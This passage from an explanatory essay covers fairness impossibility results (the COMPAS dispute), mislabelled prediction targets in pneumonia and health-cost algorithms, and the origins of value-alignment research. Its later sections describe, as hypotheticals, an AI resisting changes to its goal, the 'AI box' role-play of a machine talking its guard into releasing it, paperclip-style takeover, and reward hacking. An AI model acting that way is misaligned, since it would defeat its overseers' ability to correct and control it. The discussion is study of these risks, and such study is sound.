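The tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet innocent members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40 percent without catching more reoffenders, the tool would have to flag 280 of its innocent members instead of 120. Only 39 percent of its flags in group B would then be correct.

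The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would still have been about 27 percent, compared with 45 percent for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about three conditions for scores that estimate probabilities. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

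A short calculation shows the conflict. Call the average score of those who reoffend x, and the average of those who do not y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

If x is 0.6, then y must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and about 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. The two values of y are equal only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). Darlington found these exceptions in 1971. In Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rates are likewise equal if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

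Equal base rates guarantee that some scoring rule meets all three conditions, but that rule might give everyone the same score, which would not help a judge distinguish one defendant from another.

The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including a panel of human experts. A better learning algorithm can find a more accurate system that meets a given criterion, but people still have to choose the criterion, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people in such debates hold different views of what fairness is, even though they appear to disagree about how to measure it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the incompatibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist, so adding more criteria does not solve the problem.

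### How large the conflict is in practice

The theorems show that some disparity must remain, but it may be small. If the tool in the example had a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, with the same base rates, the false positive rates would be 10 percent for one group and about 4 percent for the other. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 6.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work by Bell and colleagues on 18 real data sets, which found that the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-offs. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports an empirical finding that a system can roughly meet several criteria at once if people tolerate small violations, and that this becomes easier as models improve.

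This helps when a system is accurate or the groups have similar base rates. It helps less with COMPAS, where the base rates were 12 percentage points apart and the score ranked a random pair of defendants correctly only about 64 percent of the time. People also have to decide what counts as a small violation. Among 10,000 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate five percentage points higher means 500 more people wrongly flagged.

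Designers can make error rates equal by using a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and finds that no common cut-off closes the gap in error rates. Lowering the cut-off to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent, the same as the other group's. The drawback is that the system then flags some members of that group at a level of risk that would not get members of the other group flagged.

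Other designers may prefer equal predictive values. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for making the most accurate decisions that satisfy this condition. If the scores are never off by more than 3 points, the predictive values will differ by at most 6 points. But the error rates will still differ wherever Chouldechova's equation requires it.

A more surprising way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats people's behaviour as a response to the decision rule, and proves that some rules can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values. By Chouldechova's equation, a tool that wrongly flags some people can do this only by making the groups' base rates equal. The result is theoretical, and to use it a court would need to know how defendants in each group respond to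 its rules.

### Criteria that can hurt the people they protect

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that the impossibility results mattered less than people supposed because the conflicting criteria were bad. They began with the simplest rule, that a system should ignore characteristics such as sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. A judge who followed the scores could therefore detain women who were less dangerous than some of the men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

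Corbett-Davies and Goel also objected to requiring equal error rates. Suppose everyone has either a 20 or a 60 percent risk of reoffending, the tool predicts each person's risk correctly, and judges detain only the riskier people. If 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B are in the riskier category, the false positive rates are 33 and 14 percent, although the judges hold everyone to the same standard. To bring group A's rate down to 14 percent, the judges would have to release about 286 of its riskier members, of whom about 171 would reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so group A's own community would suffer much of the harm.

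Calibration is not much protection either. The imaginary bank could score applicants by the default rate in their district, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. The scores could be perfectly calibrated, yet the bank would turn away people with steady jobs and spotless records because their neighbours had defaulted. American banks once used a similar practice, known as redlining, to avoid lending to minorities.

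Corbett-Davies and Goel preferred to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. This resembles the 1966 definition by Cleary's contemporary Robert Guion, under which people equally likely to succeed in a job should be equally likely to get it. With their cut-off, a judge detains a defendant if the risk is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the cut-off is 50 percent.

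Corbett-Davies and Goel's objections to the popular criteria are convincing, but their rule also requires a value judgment. Someone who thought detention as harmful as the crime it prevents would set the cut-off at 100 percent and welcome the release of the 286 people. They also acknowledge that a single cut-off may be wrong if detention harms some people more than others, and that it depends on risk estimates that biased records can distort.

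### What the criteria leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a broader objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, arguing that fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they treat it as a property of the software alone. A risk tool, for example, only advises a judge. Suppose it flags 20 percent of the innocent members of each group, but judges detain everyone it flags in the first group and only half of those it flags in the second. The tool meets its fairness criterion, but innocent people in the first group are twice as likely to go to jail.

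Selbst and colleagues also pointed out that legality often depends on reasons as well as outcomes. An employer who dismisses someone because of her race breaks the law, but may lawfully dismiss the same person for another reason, and a count of dismissals cannot distinguish the two cases. The right criterion also depends on the setting. A firm that screens résumés can correct a false positive at the interview, whereas a false positive in a criminal court may keep someone locked up. Since ideas of discrimination change through politics and lawsuits, they warned that writing one definition into code takes a side in a continuing argument.

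One reply is that any decision procedure favours some fairness criteria over others, and a written criterion at least lets other people see which. Dwork and colleagues wanted their measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. The COMPAS dispute partly supports this view. Because ProPublica published its data, Chouldechova could show why the two sides' measures disagreed, and a later researcher could find the mistake in the base rates.

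But people can inspect only what somebody has recorded. ProPublica depended on Florida's strong open-records laws and had to match scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, which produced errors in nearly 4 percent of the cases it sampled. Its table contains only scores and arrests, so it does not show which of the 805 black defendants wrongly rated high-risk a judge detained, or whether the judge would have released them without COMPAS.

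## Labels that record the wrong quantity

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which mistakes to count, but both treated a new arrest as proof that a defendant had reoffended. A predictive model learns to reproduce such labels, so if a label records the wrong quantity, the model can pass every test based on it and still do harm. Researchers studying bias and researchers studying proxies both came to work on this problem, although one of its best-known examples began as a study of pneumonia.

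### The asthma rule

Pneumonia caught outside hospital affects more than three million people a year in the United States and leads to over a million hospital admissions, according to seminar slides from Brunel University (2018). In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients would die of pneumonia. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Gregory Cooper and fourteen colleagues, including Rich Caruana, compared the methods in a 1997 paper.

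*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best. On one set of records, given a patient who died and one who survived, a network ranked the pair correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors.

Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary for the AAAS, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent these patients straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked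 so well that fewer of them died.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 asthma patients die in intensive care, but 250 would die if doctors sent them home. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly give these patients a 5 percent risk of death. Tests on other patients from the same hospital will confirm this estimate, because those with asthma also received intensive care. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthma patients home first, and 200 more of them will die.

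The model estimates P(death | patient, usual care), while the decision depends on

P(death | patient, sent home) − P(death | patient, admitted).

For the asthma patients, this difference is 0.25 − 0.05, or 20 percentage points. Other patients might have an 11 percent risk under usual care, which a hospital bed lowers by only two points. Their recorded risk is higher than the asthma patients', but they need the bed much less.

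The project decided not to use the neural networks on patients. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma rule, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that a network might contain similar rules that nobody had noticed, perhaps one for pregnant women. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

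They were probably right to worry. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the old patient records. It found the asthma rule again and two similar patterns that the original project had missed, giving lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive treatment.

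Recording the wrong quantity is a different failure from the ones Goodhart and Campbell described, which begin when people act on a measure. The pneumonia label was wrong for its purpose before anyone used it, even though the hospitals recorded deaths correctly and no patient tried to influence a score. A designer can tell the two failures apart by checking records from before anyone used the proxy. If the proxy already differed from the quantity that matters, it was wrong from the start.

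Many American school districts score teachers by how much their pupils' test results improve. These scores were poor measures of teaching to begin with, and they became worse because they encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher, Tim Clifford, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

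### Choosing what to predict

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst posted *Big Data's Disparate Impact* in 2014 and published it in a law review in 2016. The article disputed the claim by supporters of data mining that it would remove human bias from decisions. It argued that data can pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers, and that choosing a target variable, the outcome a model predicts, is itself a value judgment.

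Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, illustrate this with the example of an employer who wants to hire good sales staff. "Good" might mean personable, but the employer has sales figures and no record of who is personable. So the employer predicts sales, which defines a good employee as one who sells a lot.

According to Passi and Barocas's summary of the 2016 article, this choice can lead to discrimination in several ways. The quality the employer predicts may be more common in some groups than in others. Selecting for it can be lawful if the employer has a sound reason. But an employer might also use it to disguise selection by race or sex, or overlook another label that would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people. The records may also measure the quality less accurately for some groups, or the available data may predict it less well for them.

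Choosing a label can require a value judgment even from an employer who cares only about profit. If one label clearly predicts profit best, the employer can choose it without making such a judgment. But if two labels predict profit equally well and one of them halves the number of women hired, the employer cannot choose between them on profit alone. In the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) saw an advantage in having to write a definition down, because doing so can make explicit the beliefs, values and goals behind a project.

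Passi and Barocas found that this did not happen at the company they studied, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted loans. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

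CarCorp's business team agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance. Since dealers had different standards, the data scientists first tried to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan, but few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10 percent of the leads, and only as ranges that often overlapped. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more willing to lend to people with scores above 500, so the team redefined a good lead as someone above that score. The model was little better than a coin flip for people with scores near 500, and the company later halted the project.

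These definitions would have affected borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone a chance of reaching some dealer, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The credit score rule might have brought dealers customers they used to overlook, but someone with a score of 490 might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas did not think either definition was clearly fairer.

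The team based the choice mostly on what data it had and what more data would cost, and never discussed the ethics. This was only one abandoned project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. The case suggests that a label can have the effect of a value judgment even if nobody deliberately made one.

### Arrests as a record of crime

COMPAS, like many tools in criminal justice, uses arrests to measure crime, but police arrest some innocent people and never catch many offenders. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two districts commit a crime within two years. If police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in the first district and 40 percent in the second, the records will contain 180 arrests for the first and 120 for the second. A model that predicts risks of 18 and 12 percent will be perfectly calibrated against these records, even though people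 in the two districts commit crimes at the same rate.

A test will not expose the problem if its labels come from the same records, and Passi and Barocas point out that they usually do. A better learning algorithm would only reproduce the 18 and 12 percent more exactly. Jacobs and Wallach add that comparing COMPAS with other risk tools could be falsely reassuring, since those tools may also rely on arrests.

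The label also affects the fairness criteria. Some of the 805 black defendants whom ProPublica counted as wrongly rated high-risk may have committed crimes without being caught, and some of the 1,369 whom it counted as reoffending may have been innocent.

Passi and Barocas, citing research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, say arrests give a racially biased picture of crime. Jacobs and Wallach go further, arguing that COMPAS, by using arrests, encodes and worsens racist policing, which leads to the disparities ProPublica found. But arrest records alone cannot show how much of a disparity comes from policing. The example would produce the same 180 and 120 arrests if 360 people in one district and 240 in the other committed crimes and police caught half the offenders in each. Chouldechova's equation also implies a gap in false positive rates whenever recorded base rates differ and the other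 measures are equal, whatever causes the difference. Jacobs and Wallach's argument does show that COMPAS scores do not measure crime. To find out how inaccurately the scores reflect crime, researchers need evidence other than arrest records.

### Cost as a record of need

Health researchers had such outside evidence. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum developed it.

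Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, the label it predicted and the patients' later health records, whereas outsiders can usually see only the outputs of such an algorithm. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

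At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. These counts depend on diagnoses, so they may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But measurements such as blood tests also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Black patients were less healthy at every level of the score, not only the highest.

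The bias came from the label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted those costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

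Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference in costs. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work. Discrimination and distrust may also play a part. In a randomised trial they cite, black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was black. Whatever the reasons, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias.

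To estimate its effect, they simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the next pair to be swapped was equally healthy. The share of black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The 46.5 percent is not the result of a retrained algorithm. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict. It also brought in sick black patients from below the threshold but not sick white ones. For a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on patients they had set aside. This table describes the patients whom each model placed in the riskiest 3 percent:

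| Label | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar. That is a little generous, because the patients selected by the chronic conditions model account for about a quarter less of total costs than those selected by the cost model, a difference that might matter to an insurer. Still, any of the three labels could seem a reasonable measure of who would benefit, and the choice between them nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected.

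Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version of the algorithm. NIHCM, which funded the study, reports in *Research Insights* that Obermeyer and colleagues also offered other developers free help.

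Cost had some merit as a label, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms. But this algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, so the label was a specification error. The label also disadvantaged black patients, and later writers used the case to argue that specification error and bias are one problem.

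### Does the number measure the concept?

Social scientists have long had methods for checking whether a number measures what its users think it does. Jacobs and Wallach proposed that computer scientists use them too. The methods apply to constructs, things nobody can observe directly, such as health needs or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, people must choose quantities they can observe and make assumptions about how those quantities relate to it.

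A reliable measure gives similar answers as long as the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach's examples include Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages a person received in a one-month period starting on the date of their claim. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one period, and the person would then appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system recorded every payment correctly, but it would have calculated a different income if the person had claimed on a different day.

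Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, m = h + ε. If the errors average to zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to h. If the errors depend on a person's group, averaging doesn't remove them. Men exaggerate their height on dating sites more than women do, so even a million profiles would overstate the difference between the sexes. Likewise, more insurance claims would not have closed the $1,801 gap in the hospital's data.

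Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | What to check | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | Clifford's score rose from 6 to 96 in a year |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | Arrests leave out crimes that police never solve |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other, trusted measures | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues got a low score |
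| Discriminant | Whether it has picked up some other concept | Costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that were not used to build it | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what researchers believe about the concept | Income as a measure of social position makes wealthy students look poor but unusually healthy |
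| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Benefit claimants lost money they were entitled to |

Validity is a matter of degree, so people have to judge how well a measure must do on these checks. Several of the checks also require a second measure that people already trust, but the content check sometimes takes only thought and some reading. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The algorithm's developer could have found this out before choosing the label.

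Such checks have been slow to become routine. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) still described procedures for checking a label's validity as future work. Researchers have since applied construct validity to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that judge the output of other models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies construct validity to tests of AI agents, and argues that people who evaluate AI have given it too little attention.

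### Predicting A while hoping for B

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), two of the researchers on the hospital study, connected it with Kerr's old complaint about rewards. They argued that algorithms trained to predict badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. They considered this different from the other sources of algorithmic bias that researchers had described, and harder to detect. In the hospital study, for example, anyone who had compared the algorithm's predictions with patients' costs would have found that it treated both groups alike.

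The title changes only two words of Kerr's, but the mechanism is different. Kerr's folly requires people who respond to a reward, such as the imaginary bank's loan officers, whereas an algorithm can predict the wrong thing without anyone responding to it. Black patients did not spend less on health care to influence their scores, and most had probably never heard of the algorithm.

The two mistakes can still occur together. If a clinic learned that higher costs got its patients into the programme, it might order unnecessary tests. Costs would then become an even worse guide to need, and Goodhart's warning would apply as well. Switching the label from costs to chronic conditions would remove the reward for extra tests but create one for extra diagnoses.

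### When a new label is not enough

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", and most of the bias in their case could be fixed. They could use diagnoses and test results that the hospital had already collected, and the developer was willing to change its product. They acknowledged that other developers might behave differently.

Sometimes no better label exists. To learn how asthma patients with pneumonia would fare at home, researchers would have to send some of them home, and Caruana (2017) noted that collecting such data would be unethical. Experts can correct a readable model by hand, but only where they notice an error. In criminal justice, nobody has a complete record of who committed which crimes, so researchers cannot replace arrests with a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs.

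Even the better label in the hospital study was a proxy, because it measured how ill patients were, while the programme was supposed to find those it could help most. Some very ill patients may already have all the care that could help them, while a moderately ill patient with no regular doctor might gain a great deal. Hospitals nevertheless assume that the sickest patients are the ones who would benefit most. To check this, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme. Leaving some patients out could be ethical if the programme had too few places for everyone, unlike sending asthma patients home.

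A better label also helps only if the system's owner wants what the label measures. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, therefore separate the policymaker's idea of social welfare from the algorithm designer's private objective. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Such a university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's full tuition and divide it among four richer students, who then pay the remaining $15,000 each. Over four years, the university collects an extra $240,000. The poor student loses the scholarship even if the university's predictions are accurate and its label records exactly what it wants to know.

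## Value alignment as a research problem

Choosing a better label or bonus fixes one objective at a time. In the mid-2010s, some computer scientists began to treat specifying objectives correctly as a general problem, which they called value alignment. They broke it into smaller problems, defined it formally, and proposed a solution in which the machine is never certain what its objective is.

### Where the term came from

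The phrase "value alignment" is older than the research programme. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent with different aims and tries to motivate it with incentives. They added a complication that arises when the agent is a machine. A machine can perceive and do only a few things, so it and its user may describe the situation in different terms. The imaginary bank's managers think about ruined customers, for example, but a model that receives only payment records has no such concept. Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions necessary for trust between user and agent, and proved that it is always possible to create them.

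The paper had few readers, and the term caught on only after Stuart Russell used it twelve years later. It is not clear whether he took it from the paper. In *The Myth Of AI*, a November 2014 essay on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) argued that fear of intelligent machines was a distraction. If somebody invented a cheap drone that killed people, he wrote, it would make little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm controlled it, so society should worry about the drone.

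Russell replied in the comments that the primary concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. By quality he meant how well decisions serve the objective people have given the machine, which may not match human values. He called this mismatch the value alignment problem and wanted the field to aim for machines that are provably aligned with human values. This answers part of Lanier's argument. A killer drone is dangerous whoever controls it, but a machine that plans well may find harmful uses for things that nobody thought to guard.

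In 2015 many researchers signed an open letter about gaining the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, and Russell and others published a list of research priorities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the list as covering several topics and discussing accidents only briefly.

The two uses of the term differ over whose values count. Shapiro and Schachter wrote about one user, and Russell about the human race. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017) reports that AI researchers, when pressed, typically said they meant the user's values, which an economist would call preferences. A machine could satisfy its user's preferences perfectly and still harm other people.

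### Paperclips and forgotten variables

Before the problem had its name, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, raised its stakes by considering a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. He uses the example of a paperclip maker twice. He first uses it to show that a machine's goals need not resemble a person's, since a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change it. He later uses it to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers got the goal wrong, with the machine turning first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

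Bostrom also gave a reason to expect a machine to resist changes to its goal. If it pursues X and can foresee that switching to Y would produce less X, it has a reason to keep X as its goal. This would protect a bad goal as well as a good one, so he thought the first choice of goal extremely important. He wanted that goal to be "friendliness", citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. To suggest that people could not simply lock such a machine up, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, a role-play in which a person playing the machine tried to talk a human guard into releasing it. The role-play is weak evidence about machines, but it does show that a guard can be a weak point. By 2009, Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook also cited Yudkowsky on friendly AI.

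Wiener's factory owner went bankrupt because his machine made too many bottles. Bostrom's machine destroys things that have nothing to do with paperclips. That outcome requires a further premise, which Russell stated in his 2014 comment: if an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values.

Suppose a machine's objective counts only paperclips, which weigh a gram each, and a town has 1,000 tonnes of steel in its bridges. Each tonne would make a million paperclips. Because the objective gives bridges no value, melting down another tonne always raises the score, until no bridges remain. The same objective would be harmless in a machine with a weak planner that can only order wire from a supplier, because it would never reach this disastrous solution.

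Russell wrote "often", and the word matters. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later model, the danger is greatest where the omitted variables compete with the included ones for resources. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is likely to be true when the objective maximises or minimises something, but less obvious otherwise. A designer might therefore ask for a moderate amount, such as 15 boxes of paperclips on a shelf, with a score of −(v − 15)² when there are v boxes. The average score is then

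−(average of v − 15)² − variance of v.

If staff borrow and return boxes, and the shelf therefore holds 14 half the time and 16 the other half, the average score is −1. A machine could raise it to 0 by locking the staff out, so even a modest target can reward a machine for controlling everything that might disturb it.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) objected in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* that a formal account of alignment is useless if it counts all technology as unsafe. They defined a narrower, "strategic" kind of misalignment and proved that most learning algorithms in practical use at the time did not suffer from it. Their result weakens the paperclip argument as applied to the systems of 2020, but not as applied to more capable planners.

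### The accident agenda

Amodei, Olah and four co-authors from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI wanted to discuss the problem without superintelligence. They thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building a machine learning system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

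| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores things it would be harmful to change | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check the true objective often | Throw away a mobile phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
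| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the one in training | Wash an office pet with soap |

Only side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. When the robot encounters the pet, its objective may be right but its experience too narrow.

Amodei and colleagues argued that badly specified objectives have general causes, such as sensors that reveal only part of what matters, and don't just reflect the incompetence of individual designers. The mistakes may therefore have general remedies. One candidate was to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, so that designers would not have to list every object it should leave intact. But a robot penalised for any difference from the room's starting state will also try to stop people from changing the room.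 Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That comparison fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because it would drop the box if it suddenly did nothing.

Amodei and colleagues placed fairness and privacy outside these five problems. In the introduction, they strongly supported work on both but said the paper would discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, they listed fairness as a related topic, along with privacy, security, misuse, transparency and policy. The entry on fairness is a single question about how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate. They wrote that many of the listed topics overlap with accidents.

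Their definition did not require this division. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of need had a reasonable purpose and did harm its makers had not intended, which fits the definition of an accident. But all five problems concern the gap between what the designer wanted and what the system did, so a researcher could work on all of them without ever checking whether the harm falls mostly on one group of people.

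### A machine that is unsure what its user wants

One remedy that Amodei and colleagues listed was a machine that is uncertain about its own reward. The LessWrong entry *value learning* quotes an earlier, similar proposal to give a system a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single one.

Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot calculates that an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the owner knows which is the case and can switch the robot off, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 8, because the owner will allow only the good action. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. The benefit of waiting also depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner mistakenly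 stops half of the good actions, waiting is worth only 4, the same as acting immediately.

The machine also needs a way to learn what its owner wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998, a program watches someone act and infers the reward that would make those actions the best ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in using this for value alignment. The first is that a robot that watches a person make coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself. They solved this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, which it can do better as it learns what that reward is. The second flaw is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee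 is, even though this takes longer.

They therefore defined value alignment as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. At each step the human and the robot observe the state s and choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but only the human knows θ, which represents what the human cares about. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. The solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward.

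Their example involves making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and to begin with the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.55, so the human slightly prefers paperclips:

| The human makes | The robot then makes | Value to the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
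| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 1.1 + 49.5 = 50.6 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

A person working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot would then conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 more. The human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.1 to show that the preference is weak and gaining 0.5 when the robot responds. This works only if the robot treats the human's choice as a message. Nobody programmed either of them to teach or learn, but both benefit from doing so because they share a reward.

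Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in a best pair of strategies using only the current state and its probabilities for θ. This makes the game much easier to solve, but still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger versions of the game, using a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient might suggest the wrong recipe. The paper acknowledged that such work was still far from handling the real world.

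The game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said it would be interesting to extend it to a robot that serves several people with competing objectives, but they did not attempt this.

### A written reward as evidence

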